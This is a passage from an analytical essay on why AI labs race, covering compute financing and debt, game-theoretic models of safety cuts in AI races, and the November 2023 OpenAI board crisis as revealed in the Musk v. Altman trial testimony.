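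Even these companies now borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. These figures come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier funds a customer who then buys from that supplier. It is opaque partly because companies borrow through separate legal entities and guarantee the debts, so lenders can't easily see who would have to pay.

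The Bank is concerned with financial stability and does not claim that debt leads companies to release unsafe models. But its findings support the political economists' point that many more people have a stake in the industry's growth than when a few venture capitalists funded it. Bondholders, private lenders and shareholders far from Silicon Valley now lose money if AI revenue falls short.

The most serious technical challenge to the argument came in January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest for a fraction of the compute. If good models became cheap, laboratories might no longer need giant backers. The AI Now Institute replied that advances at the frontier would still take enormous amounts of compute, and that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Spending since then fits that reply. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies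 spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of what they forecast for 2026. This shows that the companies with the most to lose still believe frontier models need so much money, though it doesn't prove they are right.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The longest-running of these deals began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Part of the money was credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so it came back to Microsoft as OpenAI trained its models there. OpenAI got computing power at a fraction of its usual cost, and Microsoft got early access to the models and the exclusive right to sell them through Azure. According to SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*, the original agreement also forbade OpenAI to use any other cloud.

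OpenAI needed huge numbers of advanced processors working together as one machine, which it could not have afforded on its own. Microsoft built the system for OpenAI and then sold a standardized version to other customers. Rikap says investors like Microsoft and Nvidia "double dip" because they own part of a startup and also collect the money it spends on chips or cloud services.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI before ChatGPT and committed $10 billion more after ChatGPT's success. By early 2025, Microsoft had given up full exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI use another provider only if Microsoft declined the work. Microsoft was also entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, up to $92 billion, and could effectively block OpenAI's plan to become an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI had some leverage too, because its board could invoke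 a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. AI Now cites reports that OpenAI officials had proposed doing so.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts its contract with Oracle at about $300 billion. Because OpenAI has committed to buy more from Oracle than from Microsoft, it is no longer a satellite in Rikap's sense, though it still depends on other companies' data centers.

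Oracle now depends on OpenAI as well. To build what it had promised, it sold shares and bonds in November 2026 and arranged vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to their customer, according to *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (EconoTimes, 2026). Oracle then announced that the contract was fully funded and that any media reports to the contrary were wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Investors had reason to be nervous, because on October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. That day Oracle's shares fell 6 percent and those of CoreWeave, another cloud company, fell 8 percent. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cautions that this shows only a sequence of events. If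 the report did cause the falls, one disappointing revenue figure for OpenAI hurt half a dozen of its suppliers.

### From contracts to decisions

Anthropic's obligations are easier to examine than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to disclose them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. AIStockWire puts its compute contracts at $671.5 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic cannot simply cancel about $441 billion of this, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That sum includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the compute, although it can end a contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

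Anthropic has agreed to data center payments it can't cancel, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover about 30 percent of those payments. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. If Anthropic stopped improving its models and customers moved to a rival, it would still have to pay for the data centers.

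This is good evidence that slowing down alone would hurt a company, and Anthropic's position is consistent with it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will accept the rest of Amodei's plan for a slowdown only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. Investors who buy shares on that basis will expect it to try to do so.

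The contracts require payments, but a company could in principle make them by selling its existing models for longer while it tested the next one. Whether customers would wait depends on what competitors offer. Debt makes losing customers more expensive, but a company with no rivals could owe just as much without rushing its next model.

Direct evidence that an investor changed a release is rare. Rikap says that before ChatGPT, Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and build an application from the one it had. She gives this one sentence and quotes no witness, whereas Reuters cites four people for its account that Altman rushed out ChatGPT because of rumors about Anthropic. Both may be true, since Microsoft's wish for a product could explain why OpenAI had one nearly ready, and the rumors could explain the date. If Rikap is right, Microsoft sped up the release of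 a product but slowed work on more powerful models, so pressure for revenue doesn't necessarily speed up both kinds of racing.

The argument also tends to understate how much formal power some founders have. Kak and colleagues read the 2023 board crisis, in which Microsoft backed Altman, as proof that whoever has the money makes the rules. But Google's two founders held 51.5 percent of the votes in its parent company at the end of 2023, because they own shares that carry ten votes each. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders have a special class of share that lets them run the company more or less indefinitely. With their employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in governing the company. Shareholders cannot easily dismiss these founders. If they would rather grow more slowly, the founders can say so and accept a lower share price,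 as long as the company can still pay what it owes.

### Apple, Amazon and Meta

Rich companies have behaved differently from one another, though they should have behaved alike if money and competition explain the race. Apple could have afforded to compete with OpenAI but isn't among the four big spenders Fitzgerald tracks. Amazon plans to spend the most but is better known for renting computers to other labs than for its own models.

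Structural accounts explain Amazon more easily. It profits from whichever laboratory wins, so it has less need to win itself. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts worth $248 billion with Amazon. Its spending also does not depend on a belief in AGI. Fitzgerald counts executives' mentions of superintelligence on quarterly investor calls, and found none for Amazon or Google in October 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, talked about cloud customers instead.

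Amazon fits the argument less neatly because the pressure to build did not come from its shareholders. Nusca (2026), in *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth*, attributed their unhappiness with the October results to the company's spending. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI alongside "monstrous" spending on it. Asked about the cost, Jassy said "We can fund this plan" and promised to spend meaningfully more in 2027. The pressure may have come from customers who would otherwise go to Microsoft or Google, which is still a structural cause, or from Jassy's judgment that the chance won't come again.

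Apple's restraint also makes commercial sense. If models become cheap, the advantage passes to companies that own the devices, shops and software through which people use them, and those companies can let others pay for the research. AI Now points to the day in January 2025 when Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17 percent on the news about DeepSeek, while the shares of Apple, Amazon and Meta rose.

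But Meta was in much the same position as Apple. It too has enormous numbers of users and plenty of cash, and in early 2024 it had no public cloud and relied on other companies' clouds to run its models. Yet it expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026. AI Now replies that Meta sells advertising, and that AI can produce and test advertisements in vast numbers. Rikap explains Meta's free models as a bid to have developers build around its technology, much as Google did with Android. Both explanations are plausible, but an account that finds a separate reason for each company can fit almost anything a company does. Mark Zuckerberg is also Meta's founder and controls it through shares with extra votes, an advantage that Apple's chief executive lacks. A founder-centered writer would say this allowed Meta to make such a large bet, and the structural writers haven't shown otherwise.

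China is a better comparison for the structural account. Srnicek argues that Chinese companies concentrate on spreading AI through existing industries because they can't get enough advanced chips to compete at the frontier. On this view, companies with less compute race less, whoever runs them. But the Chinese government's choices also matter. In late 2020 it blocked a record $34 billion share sale by the financial company Ant Group and began fining technology firms, which shows that a state can restrain capital.

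### Why investors paid when they did

AI Now says that the bigger-is-better approach grew out of the light regulation and low interest rates of Silicon Valley's recent past. Low rates help to explain the industry's early growth, but they can't explain the years since ChatGPT, when investment in AI kept growing as borrowing became more expensive. The Bank of England suggests that AI investment may be pushing interest rates up.

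The cloud providers' incentives offer a better explanation. In 2023, according to Rikap's figures, Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised. They had a reason to favor startups that use a lot of compute, because much of the money would come back to them as cloud revenue. This incentive explains who invested and what they preferred to fund. It explains less about the timing, because cloud providers had the same incentive for years before they invested on this scale. Microsoft committed its $10 billion only after ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted such a product, so the timing owes more to ChatGPT and to the people who decided to release it.

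Investors also had better reasons to fund AI than AI Now recognized in 2025, when it wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon". Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion by Mowshowitz's count. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described investors as still willing to put money into OpenAI at a very high price. They may still lose that money, since revenue of $50 billion a year is small beside a compute plan of $856 billion. But an account that treats the boom as hype financed by cheap credit leaves out that customers are paying for the products.

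### Did the founders create the demand?

The demand for this much compute began with decisions by individuals. At OpenAI, Amodei made the case for larger models and Altman raised the money. Their success made scale the standard that every competitor had to meet, and when Amodei left to found Anthropic, he created a second company that needed as much compute. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire tracks. The figure leaves out what Google and others build for themselves, but it shows how much of the demand for rented compute comes from two companies started by a small group of former colleagues.

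AI Now replies that larger companies had already set the options the founders chose from. In its view, a few dominant firms took over AI research and also shaped what researchers counted as progress, by hiring the experts and filling the leading conferences. Rikap adds that startups which can't buy their own data centers are "born as endless rent payers". A structural writer could also argue that a founder who rejected scale, or refused the largest companies' money, would probably not be running a frontier developer today. By this argument, competition for capital would have selected similar people even if Altman and Amodei had chosen other careers.

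That reply is persuasive about the industry as a whole. Google, Baidu and Microsoft were already bidding for Hinton's team in 2012, and companies of that size would eventually have discovered what more compute could do. It is less persuasive about how fast this happened or how much the laboratories now owe. Anthropic's founders could have accepted slower growth and a smaller market share instead of signing $441 billion of contracts that the company can't freely cancel. Altman had the same choice when he made his agreements with Microsoft and Oracle. They would answer that a laboratory without compute soon has no influence over how others build AI. Their successors will have less choice, because they will inherit the contracts.

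## How does competition make cautious leaders race?

A company with heavy debts can still take its time if its customers have no better alternative. Competition takes away that freedom, and economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to show how. In most of these models, people race even though they want to avoid a disaster.

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can move faster by giving up safety.

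### The rules of the model

- Each team has a capability, c. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
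- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that giving up safety rarely changes who wins.

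Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

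s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e.

The leader can be as careful as Δ/e, or fully careful if Δ/e is 1 or more. If it took more precautions, the follower would get ahead by taking fewer, the leader would cut its own safety to regain the lead, and the cuts would continue until the leader was down to Δ/e. If it took fewer precautions than Δ/e, it would add risk without gaining anything.

The size of the lead also depends on chance. If both capabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and μ, small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². The average risk over all possible leads is then e/μ − e²/(3μ²), as long as e is no greater than μ.

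| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Risk with a lead of 0.2 | Average risk over all leads (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

The average risk depends only on the ratio of enmity (e) to μ. If the average risk is 0.67, either halving e or doubling μ reduces it to 0.42.

### Where feuds come in

The model supports the structural account because identical teams with good intentions still cut safety. If two teams know that they are equally capable, the capability gap Δ is 0 and the winner takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, take more care but can still cut safety. When enmity e and μ are both 1, two such teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and have an expected payoff of 0.25, although both could have had 0.5 by being fully careful.

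Founder-centered writers can point to enmity (e). A founder who thinks his rival is a liar, or expects him to misuse a powerful AI, will put a low value on that rival's success. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.8, so quarrels like the one between Altman and Amodei could matter a great deal.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but only the follower's enmity affects whether it will undercut the leader. A leader who would be happy to see a rival succeed must still cut safety to Δ/e if the follower hates to lose. A cautious chief executive may therefore be racing because of the character of whoever is in second place, and replacing him with someone even more cautious wouldn't help.

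Enmity can also be high without any ill feeling. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute, and would lose its customers to the winner, has reason to value a rival's success at close to zero even if the two chief executives are friends. The model uses a single number for both personal hostility and financial pressure. A biographer who wanted to show that a feud made the race more dangerous would need evidence that two friends with the same debts would have been much less averse to losing.

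### More teams

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When all the teams know each other's capabilities and e and μ are both 1, the average risk is 0.67 with two teams, 0.75 with three, 0.8 with four and 0.83 with five. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, but the effect gives founders a second way to influence the race, which is to add a team, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI and Musk did when he started xAI. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They find one exception to the effect of extra teams, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

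In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more firms mean more danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the share for speed grows as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race, even though each expects building AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that they race "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while building it.

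The number of firms also determines whether giving them more compute or money is dangerous. In this model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number, firms also use them to make the technology safer, and the risk of catastrophe falls. A government that restricted compute in a market with few competitors could therefore increase that risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs go too fast. A faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that bound all three would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

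Removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90 percent of that gap in risk. The contest's share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, and to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the labs' eagerness for the prize until they raced at that speed. The results therefore show how strong the attraction of winning would have to be to produce such a race, but they aren't evidence that it is that strong.

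In Gan's model, if a cautious leader slows one of the three labs to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two slow down too, but only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, though they agree that such a commitment works by changing what competitors do. By Gan's reasoning, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because its voluntary commitments provide for safety audits but set no limit on speed.

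### When restraint can last

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once. Real companies see what their rivals do and can respond, which makes lasting restraint possible under some conditions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

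The outcome depends on how large that risk is compared with the rewards of progress. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
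- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one example, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If two evenly matched firms both keep to the safe pace, each is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But against a rival that never slows down, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing. It will therefore slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

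The newer models leave the most room for a founder-centered account in this middle range. The firms, their profits and the danger are the same in both equilibria, so structural conditions can't explain why one occurs rather than the other. The leaders' expectations of each other can explain it, and those expectations may depend on whether one of them has broken promises before.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, examines such expectations. It begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The paper models firms that would stop if they trusted each other, but suspect that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, they always race until disaster strikes. When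 it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end, and when it is high, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

This kind of distrust is different from hostility. A leader may think a rival would do wonderful things with AI and still refuse to slow down, because he doubts the rival would stop. Two reasonable leaders can even race to disaster because each wrongly doubts that the other would stop.

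The 2013 and 2026 models differ on whether companies should know more about each other. For two teams with enmity (e) and μ both equal to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 0.5 if no team knows any team's capability and 0.67 if every team knows them all. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 0 and 0.42. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead in private before its rivals react. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help. Their model is closer to the present industry, in which companies release models repeatedly and respond to one another. However, *Racing to Ruin* finds that at moderate trust, faster news of a rival's stop can at first undermine restraint, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

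A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a simpler case for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The post shows that once the chance of losing control of AI is high enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10 percent or more. On those numbers they should be willing to stop together, and the hard part is making sure that everyone has stopped. But a commenter points out that a leader may value winning more because he hopes advanced AI will save him from dying of old age, which would raise the threshold.

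### Moloch

Many people in and around the AI industry know this argument through *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god whose name the poet Allen Ginsberg used for everything cruel in modern civilization. Alexander uses it for traps in which competition leads people to an outcome that all of them hate. He argues that such a system can continue without anyone working to sustain it, and that calling it Moloch is a way of noticing that it has no will of its own. He thinks capitalism is a big part of what the name covers, but not all of it.

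One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the owners install one, each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his off and makes $999 while the others make $699, so they begin to copy him. By the time 400 owners have switched off their filters, Steve earns only $600 and proposes a pact to use them. Everyone signs except an owner called Mike, and the pact fails.

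Steve and Mike have names and faults, so character plays a part even in this story about a system. Alexander can treat them as replaceable because the lake has so many owners. If one owner in a hundred would cheat, a lake with a thousand farms almost certainly has at least one cheat, while a group of five has about a 5 percent chance of including one. The AI industry has only a handful of frontier developers, so who runs them matters more than who runs a fish farm. A structural writer could reply that investors favor people like Steve, which would make a cheat much more likely even in a small group.

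The lake also differs from the AI race because the damage from one farm costs its owner only a dollar, while a company that caused a catastrophe would destroy itself. The company therefore has a selfish reason to be careful that Steve lacks. *Moloch*, a Future of Humanity Institute researcher's response to the essay, adds that competition doesn't always make people sacrifice everything else. If coffee growers used a pesticide that made their customers sick, journalists could easily publicize it, and sales would fall. Publicity works less well against a danger that nobody can observe until it is too late.

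### What the models take for granted

In all of these models, the modeler chooses the size of the prize. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the 2013 model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race. In their own model, two countries weigh the advantage of being first against the risks of hurrying, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risks seem larger. But they too take the advantage as given, and they assume that exactly one country will build AGI. In reality, people help determine the size of the prize. Governments can tax it or share it out, and a founder who persuades investors that the winner will take the whole market also makes winning more valuable for his rivals.

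The 2013 model also leaves out the option of not racing. Apple has largely stayed out of the AI race and remains in business selling phones. A founder can also choose other work. Someone may take his place, but the models can't show that the replacement would be as capable or as hard to trust. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players, but acknowledges that the real one may involve many companies and smaller states. It also treats the speed at which people learn to make AI safe as fixed, although companies can change that speed by spending more on safety research.

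Leaders can also misjudge how close their rivals are. If enmity is 0.4 and a leader mistakes a lead of 0.2 for one of 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, raising the risk from 0.5 to 0.75. OpenAI may have made this kind of mistake in November 2022, when it rushed out ChatGPT after hearing a rumor about Anthropic that Mallaby considers false.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. This supports the structural account, although people playing a simplified game don't have a chief executive's experience or years of grievances against a rival.

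In these models, each company is also a single decision-maker with a single view of the danger. OpenAI was nothing like that in the months before Amodei left.

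## What does the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show about persons and structures?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, chief executive, staff and main investor fought for five days over who would run the company. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Founder-centered writers tend to see a story about Altman's honesty, while structural writers see a charity losing to financial interests. Both now have far more evidence, because a lawsuit by Elon Musk brought out emails, text messages and sworn testimony. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned their charitable mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

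### What the board had the power to do

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, not to investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors choose and evaluate its chief executive and may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side paid him at least $300,000 for his work on the case. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer focused on Schizer's ignorance of AI and on how rich the nonprofit had become.

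Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents and found a 2019 OpenAI memo that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure. GeekWire's examples don't include dismissing the chief executive, and nobody at Microsoft seems to have claimed that right that weekend.

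The board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

### The five days

- Friday, November 17: At noon Pacific time Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo tell Altman that they have dismissed him. Their public statement says he was not "consistently candid" with the board. They also remove Brockman from the board, and he quits the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. She learned of the plan only the night before, and she warns Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman hears.
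- Saturday, November 18: Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his team. By that evening the legal papers are ready to file on Monday.
- Sunday, November 19: The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announces that Microsoft is prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.
- Monday, November 20: More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. Murati and Sutskever both sign.
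- Tuesday, November 21: Altman negotiates his return while Microsoft's executives comment by text message on possible directors. That night OpenAI announces that he will be chief executive again. The new board consists of D'Angelo, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until 2024. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

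Published signature counts for the staff letter vary because employees kept signing it. It had about 500 names when reporters first saw it on Monday morning and more than 700 by the evening. Those employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over. Many were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

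### How it looked at the time

The first reporters had little to go on besides the board's short statement. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) appeared on the Friday afternoon, and David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, was still calling the dismissal a "coup attempt" in 2026. The word favors Altman, because a coup is an unlawful seizure of power and the directors had the legal power to dismiss him. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

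By Tuesday, much of the coverage was about the directors' competence. MacLellan (2023) wrote in Fortune that they appeared to be "massively bungling a CEO's firing" and putting investments at risk. Microsoft came across as the injured partner. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) quoted Nadella's complaint that "surprises are bad". When the fight ended, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on a larger board.

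Later disclosures corrected parts of this. Microsoft was surprised on Friday, but by Tuesday its executives were privately rejecting candidates for the board of a charity they had no formal say in. The dismissal was rushed, but Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had collected a long file of complaints about management, though for months after the dismissal people in Silicon Valley asked "What did Ilya see?", assuming that a frightening research result had alarmed him.

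### The evidence against Altman

In an October 2025 deposition, much of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him for his 52-page memo on Altman. In its opening, Sutskever accuses Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

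Some of the complaints were about ordinary management. Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Years earlier, when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, Altman had neither agreed nor refused. Sutskever thought he should have refused outright. A more serious complaint was that Altman had misreported a colleague's opinion about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, had to go before the company's internal safety review board.

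Questioning showed that the memo was poorly sourced. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check her stories with the other people they concerned. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. His statement that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior came from Murati, who said another executive had told her. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge, although he had learned no facts since then that changed his view.

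Murati, who has firsthand knowledge, largely confirmed the charge under oath. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, that he was sometimes deceptive with her and that he undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She and Sutskever both now run competing companies, so neither is a disinterested witness.

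Toner and McCauley gave similar reasons for their votes. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described repeated crises and said the board was hearing that other people were copying Altman's dishonesty.

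Toner said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. Part of the evidence therefore passed from Murati to Sutskever to the directors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of three independent witnesses. Some of the evidence did not come through Murati, however. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Altman answered that it was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. This was a serious failure to inform the people whose job was to supervise him, though not a lie. The complaints from managers at Loopt, his first company, are also independent of anyone at OpenAI.

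The New Yorker's investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, added the most new material. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, discussed it on a legal podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026). Farrow spent a year and a half on the subject. The two interviewed more than 100 people, read previously unpublished internal memos and obtained more than 200 pages of other documents, according to a thread by Farrow quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The memos came from Amodei as well as Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

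In an interview with Remnick, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, both reporters stressed that they had found no single decisive act. Their examples range from Altman's claim to be a champion table tennis player, when he turned out to be one of the worst in the office, to an allegation that he misled directors about safety testing. They also spent months investigating lurid allegations about his private life that rivals, including intermediaries of Musk, were circulating, and found no evidence for the gravest. They were evidently willing to discard a damaging story, which makes their other findings more credible.

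Farrow and Marantz spoke with Altman more than a dozen times, counting the fact-checking. Altman said the table tennis boast was probably a joke. He described himself as a people-pleaser who dislikes conflict, admitted that this had caused problems, and said he had changed over time. He said he had changed his positions on safety to adapt to new circumstances. Farrow found the dislike of conflict believable and did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain. Marantz was harder on the changes of position, saying "either you were lying then or you're lying now."

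Altman called himself honest and trustworthy in court. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he attributed the dispute to "misunderstandings", denied that he had tried to deceive the board and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

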